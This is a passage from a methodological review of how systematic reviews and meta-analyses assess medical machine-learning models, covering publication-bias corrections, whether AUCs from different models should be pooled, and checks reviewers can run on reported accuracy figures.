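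Another analysis in the same review does suggest a small-study effect. When Nivethitha and colleagues removed eight studies with fewer than 500 participants, sensitivity fell to 86% and specificity to 89%. They called these results comparable and concluded that very small cohorts had not influenced the pooled estimate. However, the diagnostic odds ratio implied by sensitivity and specificity fell from 116 to 50, even though the changes in percentage points were small. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the fall, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

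In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of models that detect osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, in the hip. Deeks' test suggested publication bias in five of 13 subgroups, and the reviewers then applied trim-and-fill to those five.

Trim-and-fill assumes that the funnel plot would be symmetrical if every study had been published. It removes the most extreme small studies on the favourable side until the plot looks balanced, then estimates a new centre from the remaining studies. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the new centre, and pools the real and invented studies.

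| Subgroup | Studies | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard system for staging the disease | 5 | 162 | 172 |
| Internal validation | 7 | 230 | 202 |
| Single hospital | 6 | 318 | 271 |
| Several hospitals | 6 | 135 | 115 |
| Deep learning | 9 | 201 | 180 |

The corrected odds ratio rose in the first subgroup, although adding missing studies with poor results should lower it. Either the method added studies on the favourable side, or the corrected figure came from a different pooling model than the original. Test results are also unstable in subgroups this small. The staging subgroup shares four of its five studies with the external-validation subgroup, where Deeks' test was not significant, so replacing one study was enough to change the test's result.

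Lu and colleagues concluded that publication bias had limited influence because the confidence intervals before and after correction overlapped. This is a weak check because the interval for the first subgroup was so wide (61 to 430) that even halving the odds ratio would have left a large overlap. They do warn that Deeks' test has low power with few studies and that disappointing models are less likely to be published. Their search left out trial registries and grey literature (work published outside journals), where they might have found some of the missing results.

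The fatty-liver reviewers were reassured by a non-significant test, and the osteonecrosis reviewers by a significant one followed by a small correction. It is hard to see what result would have led either team to change its main estimate.

### A model built for machine-learning studies

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to correct published accuracies while allowing for learning curves. They began with studies that use brain scans to tell people with a disorder from healthy people. Of the 31 Alzheimer's studies they list, the four that reported perfect accuracy had 31 to 60 participants, and the largest, with 448, reported the lowest accuracy, 0.72. Models shouldn't get worse with more data, so the team attributes the pattern to overfitting and publication bias.

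Their method has four parts. The first is a power law for the true learning curve:

true accuracy = A + α × n^β

Here n is the number of participants, and A is the limit that accuracy approaches as n grows. Both α and β are negative, so accuracy starts below A and rises towards it, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The second part is overfitting to the test set, for example by reusing it while adjusting the model. The team assumes that this adds ζ/√n to the average result, where ζ (zeta) measures how severe the overfitting is. Individual results vary by chance around the average, with a standard deviation of c/√n.

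The third part is truncation. A result appears only if it exceeds a threshold, which may differ by sample size. The average published accuracy is then:

A + α × n^β + ζ/√n + (c/√n) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

The last term is the same correction as in the truncation example, with z calculated from the inflated average. One of the team's simulated problems had A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. The table adds a fixed publication threshold of 0.80 to these values.

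| Participants | True accuracy | With overfitting | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

True accuracy rises with sample size while published accuracy falls, as in the brain-scan studies.

The fourth part estimates the true curve from published results. An ordinary regression would follow the downward trend, so Saidi and colleagues use truncated regression to look for values of A, α, β, ζ and c that would produce the observed averages and spreads after low results were cut off. Nobody knows the real cut-off thresholds, so the team estimates them from the lowest published accuracies at neighbouring sample sizes.

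### Simulations and real data

The team first generated results from its own equation, with 100 imaginary research groups at each sample size, and hid the results below a threshold. The method closely recovered the true curve. This shows that the fitting procedure works when the equation is correct, but it can't show whether the equation describes real research.

The second simulation was a better test because the results came from actual models. Twenty groups at each sample size trained classifiers on artificial data. Each group made the common mistake of selecting its predictors using all the data before setting aside the test cases. Only accuracies above a threshold were kept, and the estimated curve was again close to the true one.

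With real studies, there is no true curve to compare against. So in the paper's 2024 preprint, Saidi and colleagues compared three of their estimated limits with large studies published after the reviews that supplied their data.

| Brain-scan task | Estimated limit (95% CI) | Accuracy in a later large study | Size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
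| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The Alzheimer's result falls inside its interval, the schizophrenia result only just does, and the autism result is well below its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large autism study's model could be improved, but the estimate may also be too high, since it came from only 17 studies. A separate autism estimate, based on studies using several kinds of data, was 0.72 (0.65 to 0.77), which is compatible with 0.75.

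The comparison is also too lenient. If a result below the interval can be attributed to a poor model, only a result above it would count against the method. Three comparisons, one of them a miss, provide little support for using the limits to correct a published average.

### Weak points in the assumptions

The Alzheimer's list provides little data for such a flexible model. The model has five unknown values, plus a threshold for each sample size, and it relies on the spread of results among studies of the same size. But 20 of the 31 studies were the only one of their size, so no spread could be measured for them. The team proves that the true curve can be recovered with enough published results at each size, but acknowledges that the proof gives little guidance on how many are enough.

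Before fitting the model, the team also discarded roughly the lowest 10% of published accuracies as outliers. The lowest remaining results set the thresholds, so the thresholds depend on which results were discarded. The discarded results also suggest that there is no sharp cut-off, since some studies with poor accuracy do get published. A chance of publication that rises gradually with accuracy would be more realistic.

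The equation assumes that a whole field follows one learning curve, although its studies use different scanners, patients and types of model. In the attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) data, the estimated limit was 0.59 (0.50 to 0.68), but the largest study, with 1,177 participants, reported an accuracy of 0.90. Even with the limit at 0.68 and the most overfitting and chance variation that the team's settings allow, the expected accuracy at that size is about 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The equation therefore can't account for the 0.90 result, which may have come from a better method, easier patients or an error.

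The equation does not include case mix. If larger studies include patients who are harder to classify, true accuracy will fall as sample size increases, and the method will wrongly attribute the fall to overfitting and selection.

Another objection is that some leakage doesn't shrink as studies grow. The term ζ/√n suits leakage from reusing a small test set, because a larger set leaves less room for lucky results. But in Kapoor and Narayanan's high blood pressure example, the predictors included drugs for high blood pressure, which reveal the answer just as well in 10,000 patients as in 100. If leakage of this kind adds 0.05 to every study's result, the method will overestimate the limit A by 0.05.

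Accuracy falls as sample size grows in these fields, which suggests that at least part of the bias depends on size. The studies also classify people's current condition, so their models are unlikely to have used information from the future. However, there could still be a constant bias alongside the one that shrinks. It is therefore safer to use the estimated limits as a rough indication that small studies exaggerate accuracy than as estimates of the accuracy a clinic would get.

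### Selection models and sensitivity analyses

A selection model describes both how results vary across all studies and how the chance of publication depends on the result. Saidi and colleagues' sharp threshold is one version. In reviews of treatment trials, the chance of publication often depends on the p-value. Kicinski cites an earlier comparison in which a selection model outperformed funnel-plot methods, but left selection models out of the simulation because they took too long to compute.

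For diagnostic accuracy, a chance that rises smoothly with the result makes more sense than a cut-off at p = 0.05. If results follow a normal distribution and so does each study's tendency to be published, then:

average published result = true average + s × ρ × φ(c) / Φ(c)

Here s is the standard deviation of the results across all studies, ρ is the correlation between a study's result and its tendency to be published, and c is the value for which Φ(c) equals the share of studies published.

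Suppose a review finds an average log odds ratio of 4.10, as in the 200-patient example, and s is 1.5. The published studies alone say little about ρ or the share published, so reviewers can try several values to see how much the answer changes. This is a sensitivity analysis. With ρ = 0.5:

| Assumed share published | Corrected odds ratio | Sensitivity at 92% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 84% |
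| 80% | 46 | 80% |
| 50% | 33 | 74% |
| 20% | 21 | 65% |

The share in the last row is close to the share of completed AI studies with disclosed results in the registry follow-up. But many studies go unpublished for lack of money or patients, so ρ may be much lower than 0.5 and the true sensitivity higher than 65%. With ρ = 0.2, the corrected sensitivity in that row would be 78%. If publication were unrelated to results, ρ would be zero and no correction would be needed, whatever share of studies was missing.

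The formula uses one number per study, but reviewers usually pool sensitivity and specificity together because changing the cut-off raises one and lowers the other. In 2014, van Enst and colleagues wrote that no test for publication bias handled the two jointly. Statisticians have since developed selection models that do. Reviewers assume that a certain share of studies was published, re-estimate the summary ROC curve, and repeat this with smaller shares to see how far the curve drops.

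Analysts correcting for publication bias also have to assume which result influences publication. A team may not publish a screening model if its sensitivity is too low, while low specificity may matter more for a model that confirms a diagnosis. A correction based on the odds ratio doesn't distinguish between the two, so it could lower the wrong estimate. Running the analysis once under each assumption shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

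## Whether results from different models should be pooled

Selection models correct a pooled average for missing studies, but the correction is useful only if the average is meaningful. Reviews of medical machine learning often average results from models that different teams built with different algorithms and data. Statisticians and clinicians disagree about whether reviews should do this.

### What a random-effects meta-analysis estimates

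A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every study measured the same true value and that results differ only by chance. Brini and Leung compare this to several people measuring the height of one wall. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true value, as when researchers measure depression at different clinics. Each result then has three parts:

observed result = μ + u + e

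Here μ is the average of the true results, u is the gap between this study's true result and that average, and e is chance error. The analysis estimates μ and τ (tau), the standard deviation of u across studies. It weights each study by:

weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

In this formula, s is the study's standard error. Suppose one study has a standard error of 0.05 and another, with a test set one sixty-fourth the size, has a standard error of 0.40. A fixed-effect analysis gives the first study 64 times the weight of the second. If τ is 0.6, a random-effects analysis gives it only 1.4 times the weight, because even a very large study shows little about other teams' models.

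Reviewers often pool AUCs on the logit scale, which keeps the resulting intervals between 0 and 1. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting Future Falls* (2026) adds that logits better fit the assumption of a normal distribution. The choice of scale can change the pooled AUC considerably. If two studies, each with 50 ill and 150 healthy patients, report AUCs of 0.75 and 0.95, a fixed-effect analysis gives 0.91 on the original scale and 0.81 on the logit scale. This is because the higher AUC has the smaller standard error on the original scale but the larger one on the logit scale. A random-effects analysis with the τ above gives nearly the same result on both scales, about 0.86 on the original and 0.87 on the logit.

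### An example with 12 studies

Suppose a review of 12 studies finds a pooled AUC of 0.85. On the logit scale, this is 1.73, with a standard error of 0.18 and a between-study standard deviation (τ) of 0.6.

confidence interval: 1.73 ± 1.96 × 0.18 = 1.38 to 2.09, or an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89

prediction interval: 1.73 ± 2.23 × √(0.6² + 0.18²) = 0.34 to 3.13, or an AUC of 0.58 to 0.96

The 2.23 comes from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of studies. If the estimates are right, about 14% of new, similar studies would have a true AUC below 0.75, and 22% would have one above 0.90.

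Adding studies would make the average more precise but would not reduce the differences between models. With 100 studies of the same kind, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.83–0.86, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.63 to 0.95.

Brini and Leung recommend the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for uncertainty in τ and usually widens the confidence interval. They also recommend reporting prediction intervals routinely for meta-analyses of ten or more studies.

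*Predictive performance of machine learning models in acute ischemic stroke* closely resembles the example. It pooled the best models from 12 studies, got an AUC of 0.87 (CI 0.83 to 0.91), and described this as strong overall performance. If the studies were about equally precise, the published figures imply a prediction interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.97. In their sepsis review, Lee and colleagues got a pooled AUC of 0.913 (CI 0.887 to 0.933), with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. They treated the overall average as a secondary result and focused on subgroups.

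### What I² measures

If studies have similar standard errors, I² (the share of their variation not due to chance) is roughly:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In the 12-study example, a typical study has a standard error of about 0.17, so I² is 93%. Only the size of the test sets changes in the next table.

| Size of the test sets | I² | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 56% | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
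| As in the example | 93% | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Ten times as large | 99% | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.58 to 0.96 |

The models' true AUCs vary by the same amount in all three rows. I² rises only because larger test sets reduce sampling error, so it doesn't measure how much performance varies.

Two reviews show that I² can be a misleading measure of spread. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, on patients with chronic lung disease, had an I² of 99.5%, with AUCs from 0.682 to 0.866. *Predictive model for CRT risk in cancer patients*, on blood clots linked to catheters, had an I² of only 59.1%, although it gives a wider AUC range, from 0.470 to 1.000. Chance probably explains more of the variation in the second review.

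Brini and Leung advise against labelling I² as low or high, or using it to decide whether to pool results. I² can be 99% even when all the AUCs are between 0.84 and 0.86, if the studies are large enough.

### Pooling sensitivity and specificity

Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately can misrepresent even a single model. In the earlier example of two cut-offs on one ROC curve, one team reported 64% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the other reported 88% and 80%. The averages are 76% and 87.5%. But at a specificity of 87.5%, the model's sensitivity is 80%, so the averages describe a worse model than the one both teams tested.

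The bivariate model analyses each study's sensitivity and specificity as a pair. It converts them to logits and assumes that the pairs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. It then estimates the average and standard deviation of each logit and the correlation between the two, which tends to be negative when studies use different cut-offs.

Reviewers can plot the result as an average point surrounded by a region where a new study's true sensitivity and specificity are expected to fall. They can't tell from the model which cut-off would produce the average point, because the pooled studies used many different ones.

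Statisticians proposed the bivariate model for diagnostic reviews in 2005, but many reviewers still don't use it. *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (White, Phua and colleagues, 2024) examined 242 meta-analyses of imaging tests, not limited to AI. Of these, 60% used the bivariate model and 22% used a univariate model, which ignores the correlation between sensitivity and specificity. Only 33% considered the effect of different cut-offs.

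### The case against pooling

In *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (*European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, July 2026), Gupta, Sileshi and colleagues argue that pooling is inappropriate in most reviews of medical models. They object mainly that different models share no "true AUC" for a meta-analysis to estimate. Unlike ten trials of the same drug, ten machine-learning studies may test ten models with different training data, designs and validation methods.

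They also object to averaging AUC, because it depends on how patients rank within one dataset. Sensitivity and specificity are also measured at different cut-offs. They consider weighting by test-set size inappropriate. A large test set makes a result more precise, but it doesn't make the model better or the patients in it more typical.

Gupta and colleagues accept pooling mainly when researchers have tested one model on several samples. Otherwise, they want reviewers to describe each study's data, outcome definition and validation, and to give any summary figures separately for each group of comparable studies.

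*Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health*, a review of 116 studies, did not pool their results, for similar reasons. The studies covered several conditions, including endometriosis and diabetes in pregnancy. In addition, 31 studies tested several algorithms on the same data, and some studies shared patients from public datasets. The range of conditions is a strong argument against one overall average. The repeated tests and shared patients are weaker arguments, because reviewers can select one result per dataset or use a method that allows for the overlap.

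The objection to weighting is also weaker against random-effects analyses, because test-set size has little influence on the weights when τ is large, as it usually is in this field. The bivariate model deals with part of the cut-off problem. The objection that different models have no common true AUC applies whichever statistical method is used.

### The case for pooling

Defenders of pooling reply that a random-effects analysis does not assume one true AUC. Kazemian, Vaziri and Hosseini (2026) cite Gupta's paper and make this point in *Interpreting predictive performance in AI-based CCTA adipose-tissue models*, an October letter to the same journal. They accept that AUC varies with the patients and the task, but say reviewers can still pool it. The result is the mean of an assumed distribution, and it may not match any particular model's performance.

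Brini and Leung defend pooling in health research generally. They argue that meta-analysis would be impossible if studies had to be perfectly similar, and that reviewers should pool results if the average answers a meaningful clinical question. For example, a review could combine studies of remote care for diabetes and for lung disease to estimate its overall effect, then check whether the effect differs between the two diseases. A prediction interval would show how much results vary.

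Defenders of pooling can also point out that narrative summaries have their own weaknesses. Without an average, reviewers may resort to vote counting, which means counting the studies that reached some threshold. The earlier review of suicide prediction did this by counting the studies with an accuracy or AUC above 70%. Such a count treats an AUC of 0.71 the same as one of 0.95, and a study of 50 patients the same as one of 50,000.

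A reviewer who describes the studies in words also gives some of them more weight than others, but readers can't see those weights. In a meta-analysis, the weights come from a published formula, so anyone with the data can recalculate the result and see how much it depends on any single study.

### Where the two sides disagree

Neither side believes that all the models share one true AUC, and both recommend separate summaries for studies that differ in important ways. They disagree about whether the published models can be treated as a sample from one population. A prediction interval treats the next study and the previous ones as draws from the same population. But teams choose their algorithms and patients, and whether a result is published may depend on how good it is.

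The value of the average therefore depends on who is using it. Knowing that a new model's AUC might be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.96 is little help to a hospital considering one product, but a research funder might find the same interval useful as evidence that performance in the field is still unpredictable.

The exception that Gupta and colleagues allow, pooling tests of a single model, also means averaging over a distribution. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* that even one model's AUC can vary with the patient population, the standard of care and the definitions of its predictors. Unlike a distribution across different models, however, this one describes a model that a hospital could install. *Machine learning for the prediction of acute kidney injury post cardiac surgery* came closer to this kind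 of pooling by limiting its meta-analysis to models that researchers had tested on at least two independent datasets.

A pooled AUC is defensible as a description of published results if the review also gives a prediction interval. It is much harder to defend as a forecast of one model's performance or as a way to rank algorithms.

### Ranking algorithms by their pooled AUC

*Machine learning based prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2024) compared algorithms by their pooled AUCs. It covered 32 machine-learning models and 26 conventional ones from 20 studies that used health records to predict heart disease and stroke.

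| Type of model | Pooled AUC | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.865 | 0.812 to 0.917 |
| Deep learning | 0.847 | 0.766 to 0.927 |
| Conventional risk score | 0.765 | 0.734 to 0.796 |

The reviewers concluded that random forests and deep learning both significantly outperformed the conventional score. If the pooled results were independent, the confidence interval for the advantage over that score would run from 0.04 to 0.16 for random forests and from −0.004 to 0.168 for deep learning. The deep-learning interval includes zero, so that advantage would not be significant.

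Even if one algorithm performed significantly better on average, that wouldn't show that the algorithm was the reason. Heterogeneity was very high (I² above 99%), and each algorithm's average came from different studies. The studies used between 5 and 826 predictors, and the share of people who developed disease ranged from about 1% to 23%. An algorithm could score highest because teams used it with richer data or with patients who were easier to classify.

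Suppose three studies test a conventional score and get AUCs of 0.89, 0.74 and 0.71. Only the first, whose patients are the easiest to classify, also tests a random forest, which gets 0.90. The average AUC is then 0.90 for random forests and 0.78 for the score, a gap of 0.12, even though the gap is only 0.01 when both are tested on the same patients.

Liu and colleagues had the data to reduce this problem, because they included a conventional model only if its study had also tested a machine-learning model on the same data. They could have calculated the difference between the two types of model within each study and pooled those differences, but they averaged each type separately.

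Other reviews rank the algorithms differently. The next table adds *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, which covers narrowed heart arteries, and *Artificial intelligence for predicting paediatric acute kidney injury*. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

| Review | Conventional score or logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network or deep learning | Gradient boosting |
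|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.847 | – |
| Narrowed heart arteries | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 (XGBoost) |
| Kidney injury in children | 0.786 | – | 0.768 | 0.873 |

Neural networks performed much better than the conventional score in the first review but slightly worse than logistic regression in the third. The definition of machine learning also varies. Liu and colleagues didn't count logistic regression as machine learning, but *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017), one of the studies they reviewed, did.

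### Several results from the same patients

Rankings are even less reliable when one dataset supplies many of the results. Kazemian and colleagues discuss a review of models that use fat around the heart's arteries to predict heart disease. Its main analysis pooled 74 results, and deep learning had the highest AUC, but all six deep-learning results came from one study of 100 patients. The difference between types of algorithm was statistically significant when the reviewers included every result (p < 0.001), but not when they kept only the best result from each study (p = 0.061).

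The same review included two AUCs from one cohort of 43,884 people, both measured on training data. Leaving out either one lowered the pooled AUC from 0.819 to about 0.80. The reviewers removed only one result at a time, so they couldn't tell how much the cohort as a whole affected the average.

Treating related results as independent can also make the confidence interval too narrow. *Beyond genomics*, a review of models that classify thyroid lumps, pooled 16 AUCs, eight of them from a single study, and reported an interval of only 0.81 to 0.84.

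A multilevel model can separately estimate the variation between studies and the variation between models within a study. *Machine learning models for adverse drug reaction prediction* used one to pool 30 results from nine studies. On the logit scale, the variance was 0.20 between studies and 0.23 within them, so models in the same study differed about as much as the studies did. An analysis with one AUC per study gave a similar average AUC (0.832, compared with 0.841) but estimated a variance of only 0.21, about half the multilevel model's total of 0.43.

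### Pooling reviews of oral cancer

Jodalli, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection*, pooled the results of other reviews. They found 15 systematic reviews but could combine only six, and only for sensitivity. The average sensitivity was 0.90 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99, prediction interval 0.71 to 0.96).

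These intervals are inconsistent. A prediction interval covers both the uncertainty in the average and the spread around it, so its upper limit can't be lower than the confidence interval's if the two intervals come from the same analysis.

The standard errors are also inconsistent. Three of the six reviews have the same sensitivity (0.90) and the same confidence interval (0.86 to 0.93), but Jodalli and colleagues list their standard errors as 0.004, 0.005 and 0.187. On the logit scale, that interval implies a standard error of about 0.20. If the analysis used the two smallest values, they would have roughly doubled the weight of those reviews.

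The choice of reviews also affects the pooled result. The six that Jodalli and colleagues pooled had sensitivities of 0.85 to 0.98. They left out a review with a pooled sensitivity of 0.43, explaining that it and one other review lacked enough statistical information, but they included that other review in the pool. They had good reason to distrust the excluded review, which they rated critically low in quality, but leaving it out removed the only poor pooled sensitivity.

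Defenders of pooling could fairly say that these are errors in applying the method, not flaws in the method itself. But even if the method were applied correctly, the prediction interval would describe the average sensitivity in a future review. A clinic needs to know the sensitivity of one model, which could vary far more.

### Pooling only similar models

The review of catheter-related clots was stricter and pooled only six logistic-regression models. It excluded machine-learning models because the five studies that used them shared the same sample and their methods differed too much from regression. The pooled AUC was 0.81 (CI 0.76 to 0.86).

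Excluding the five overlapping studies prevented one group of patients from counting five times. But using the same algorithm didn't make the studies comparable in other ways. If the six studies were about equally precise, the published figures imply a prediction interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.92. The reviewers didn't analyse subgroups because the studies were of different types, but those differences are also a reason to doubt the overall average.

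Matching studies by patients and outcome would probably help more than matching them by algorithm. *Diagnostic, predictive, and therapeutic approaches for impacted canines* (Yi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) grouped studies by whether they addressed diagnosis, prediction or treatment, and didn't average across the groups. But stricter matching leaves fewer studies in each group, and the variation between studies (τ) is hard to estimate from only five or six.

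### Comparing models on the same patients

A study that tests two models on the same patients avoids several of these problems. The case mix, outcome definition and reference standard are the same for both models, so neither model's AUC is higher merely because its task was easier. Reviewers can then calculate the difference between the two AUCs in each study and pool those differences across studies.

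The comparison is also more precise. In the earlier example, AUCs of 0.93 and 0.89 came from separate groups of patients, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.12. If both had come from the same patients and their errors had a correlation of 0.67, the interval would have narrowed to −0.01 to 0.09.

The size of the difference still depends on which conventional model the team chooses. *Machine learning prediction of sudden cardiac death incorporating multiple lipid markers* tested several models on people from one Taiwanese community. In internal validation, the random forest had an AUC of 0.824, which was 0.087 higher than the Framingham score (0.737) and 0.048 higher than PROCAM, another established score (0.776). None of the other machine-learning models was significantly better than Framingham, so a paper that reported only the random forest would have overstated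 how well machine learning performed.

Authors may also favour their own model, even unintentionally. They may spend months adjusting it but run an older model with default settings or missing predictors. They may compare the best of ten new models with a single old one, which inflates the difference through selection. If the new model performs worse, they may not publish the comparison at all.

A new model can also have an advantage because it was designed for the type of patient it is tested on. *A novel machine learning-based cancer-specific cardiovascular disease risk score* reports an AUC of 0.84 for its own model in patients with breast cancer, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for established scores. The new model was designed for people with cancer, and the established scores for the general population. The comparison may show that cancer patients need their own score, but it doesn't show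 that machine learning is better than regression.

A team can separate the two explanations by fitting a conventional regression to the same training data, with the same predictors. If the machine-learning model beats the established score but not the new regression, its advantage probably comes from the local data or extra predictors. Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in a later study of 469,496 UK patients, *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*. They tested machine-learning models against QRISK3, the established UK score, and against conventional Cox regression, which predicts the time until an event.

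## What reviewers can do at each step

Reviewers can keep a review from adding to publication bias and the problem of non-comparable metrics, and they can often recover numbers that a paper left out. They can't publish other people's missing results or make every team test on the same patients.

### Protocol

Brini and Leung recommend that reviewers register their protocol, or plan, before the search in a public registry such as PROSPERO (which specialises in systematic reviews) and explain any later changes. Reviewers who have already seen the results may choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most striking average.

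The protocol should first define the question. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) recommends specifying the population, the model under review, any comparator model, the outcome, the timing, the setting and the model's intended use. A sepsis review might cover adults on general wards, any machine-learning model, a standard bedside score as the comparator, and predictions made 6 hours before onset. A study of intensive care patients would then belong in a separate group, regardless of its AUC. The protocol should define the reference standard in the same detail. Naming "Sepsis-3" isn't enough, because teams that use this name may establish infection in different ways.

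Reviewers also need to choose a main metric. Sensitivity and specificity together suit a model that gives a yes-or-no answer, while AUC suits one that ranks patients by risk. The protocol should state how the review will handle studies that don't report the main metric, because leaving them out may remove the weakest results.

Finally, the protocol needs a rule for choosing one result per study. A paper that tests five models on two groups of patients at three cut-offs has 30 results to choose from. One possible rule is:

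1. Prefer external validation to internal validation.
2. Prefer results per patient to results per image.
3. Use the model that the methods section names as the main one. If it names none, use the model with the median result.
4. Use the cut-off that the team fixed before testing.

Many reviewers take the highest result instead, which adds their own selection to the authors' and can raise the pooled AUC, as in the liver-cancer meta-analysis described earlier.

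### Search

Reviewers need to search beyond journals, but the evidence on how much each additional source contributes is patchy. Most of it comes from the follow-ups of registered studies and conference abstracts described earlier.

| Source | Evidence on what it adds |
|---|---|
| Results posted on a registry | Of 316 completed AI studies, 52 had results in a journal and another 13 only on the registry (Maru and colleagues) |
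| Preprints | Of 842 AI studies, eight had a preprint and no other results (Maru and colleagues) |
| Conference abstracts | Of 405 imaging abstracts, 29% had no full paper within five years, and these reported slightly lower accuracy (Cherpak and colleagues) |
| Letters to investigators | One follow-up of registered test-accuracy studies used them, but there is no separate figure for what they added |
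| Regulators' summaries | No estimate seems to exist |

Searching the registry therefore increased the number of studies with results by a quarter. Some of the 13 used AI only for analysis, so fewer than 13 would have supplied an accuracy figure. The preprint figure is probably too low, for the reason given earlier. Regulators' summaries are worth searching even without such evidence, because a company may have submitted a test of its product that it never published.

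Some reviewers exclude preprints and conference papers because they expect them to be less complete. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) found no significant difference between journal articles, preprints and conference papers in how many items they covered from a reporting checklist. This doesn't show that the studies were equally sound, but reviewers can judge soundness during appraisal.

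Brini and Leung warn that search terms written by generative AI can return more records and still miss relevant papers. They want a human expert to check the terms against published guidelines for search strategies.

Reviewers should record missing results as well as the ones they find. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues) recommends a matrix with a row for each eligible study and a column for each planned meta-analysis, showing whether a result is available. If a result is missing, reviewers look for the reason in the registry entry and the protocol, or ask the investigators. Many machine-learning studies have neither document, but reviewers can still compare a paper's methods with its results. If the methods describe tests at two hospitals and the results cover only one, the second hospital's result is missing and may have been worse.

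### Rebuilding the two-by-two table

Reviewers who know how many patients were ill and how many were healthy can turn sensitivity and specificity back into counts. They multiply each figure by the size of its group and look for a nearby whole number that, divided by the group size, rounds to the published figure. If there is none, the figure is impossible. With 50 ill patients, for example, sensitivity cannot be 0.85, because 42 correct answers give 0.84 and 43 give 0.86.

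An impossible figure can have an innocent explanation. The team may have excluded patients after counting them, mistyped a digit, or averaged the figure over cross-validation folds. Suppose four folds contain 13, 13, 12 and 12 ill patients, and the model detects 13, 13, 9 and 8 of them. The average of the four sensitivities is 0.854, which rounds to 0.85, but the model detected 43 of the 50 patients overall, a sensitivity of 0.86.

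This check becomes weaker as studies grow, because with 100 or more ill patients, every sensitivity with two decimal places is possible. But reviewers can still check metrics against each other. If a paper on 50 ill and 150 healthy patients reports a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.92, the model classified 42 + 138 = 180 of the 200 patients correctly, so its accuracy was 0.90. If the paper reports an accuracy of 0.93, at least one number or description is wrong.

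Sometimes more than one table fits. Suppose the same paper had reported only an accuracy of 0.90 and a PPV of 0.78. Three tables match these figures after rounding:

| True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7 | 12 | 138 | 0.86 |
| 42 | 8 | 12 | 138 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 10 | 11 | 139 | 0.80 |

The reviewer should report the range from 0.80 to 0.86 or ask the authors for the counts. One more decimal place in the accuracy would have shown which table was correct, because 0.900 fits only the second table.

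### Software for consistency checks

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) automates these checks. The simplest method tries every possible pair of true positives and true negatives, calculates the metrics for each, and keeps the pairs that match all the published scores. With 50 ill and 150 healthy patients, there are 51 × 151 = 7,701 pairs. If none fits, the scores can't have come from the experiment as described. For test sets of more than about 10,000 cases, a faster version tries each number of true positives and solves for the true negatives.

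The tests are available in a free Python package, described in *mlscorecheck* (2023). Users enter the scores, the possible rounding error and a description of the experiment, including any cross-validation. If the scores come from one test set, users can choose from 20 metrics, including accuracy, F1 and the diagnostic odds ratio. If the scores are averages over folds or datasets, the package supports only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy. Neither list includes AUC.

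Fazekas and Kovács stress that a failed test shows with certainty that there is an error, either in the scores or in the reviewer's understanding of the experiment. Passing proves much less, because a model whose training data included the test patients could still have consistent scores. Another team traced overoptimistic results in 11 papers on predicting premature birth from electrical signals in the womb to data leakage, but it had to rebuild the methods to do so.

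Fazekas and Kovács describe an earlier analysis that used this approach on more than 100 papers about outlining blood vessels in images of the retina. The papers used the same test images, but teams evaluated their algorithms inconsistently, so most ranked algorithms on figures that weren't directly comparable. Ordinary reading had missed this problem, and a reviewer who matched the studies only by dataset would have thought the comparison was fair.

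### Choosing an appraisal tool

Once reviewers have the numbers, they need to judge how far to trust them. The right tool depends on whether they are assessing a prediction model, a diagnostic result or a whole meta-analysis.

PROBAST+AI is for models that estimate the probability of a diagnosis or a future outcome, whether they use regression or machine learning. It has 16 questions on the quality of a model's development and 18 on the risk of bias in its evaluation. Moons and colleagues separate the two because a sound evaluation can reliably show that a badly built model performs poorly, and data leakage in the evaluation can make a well-built model look better than it is.

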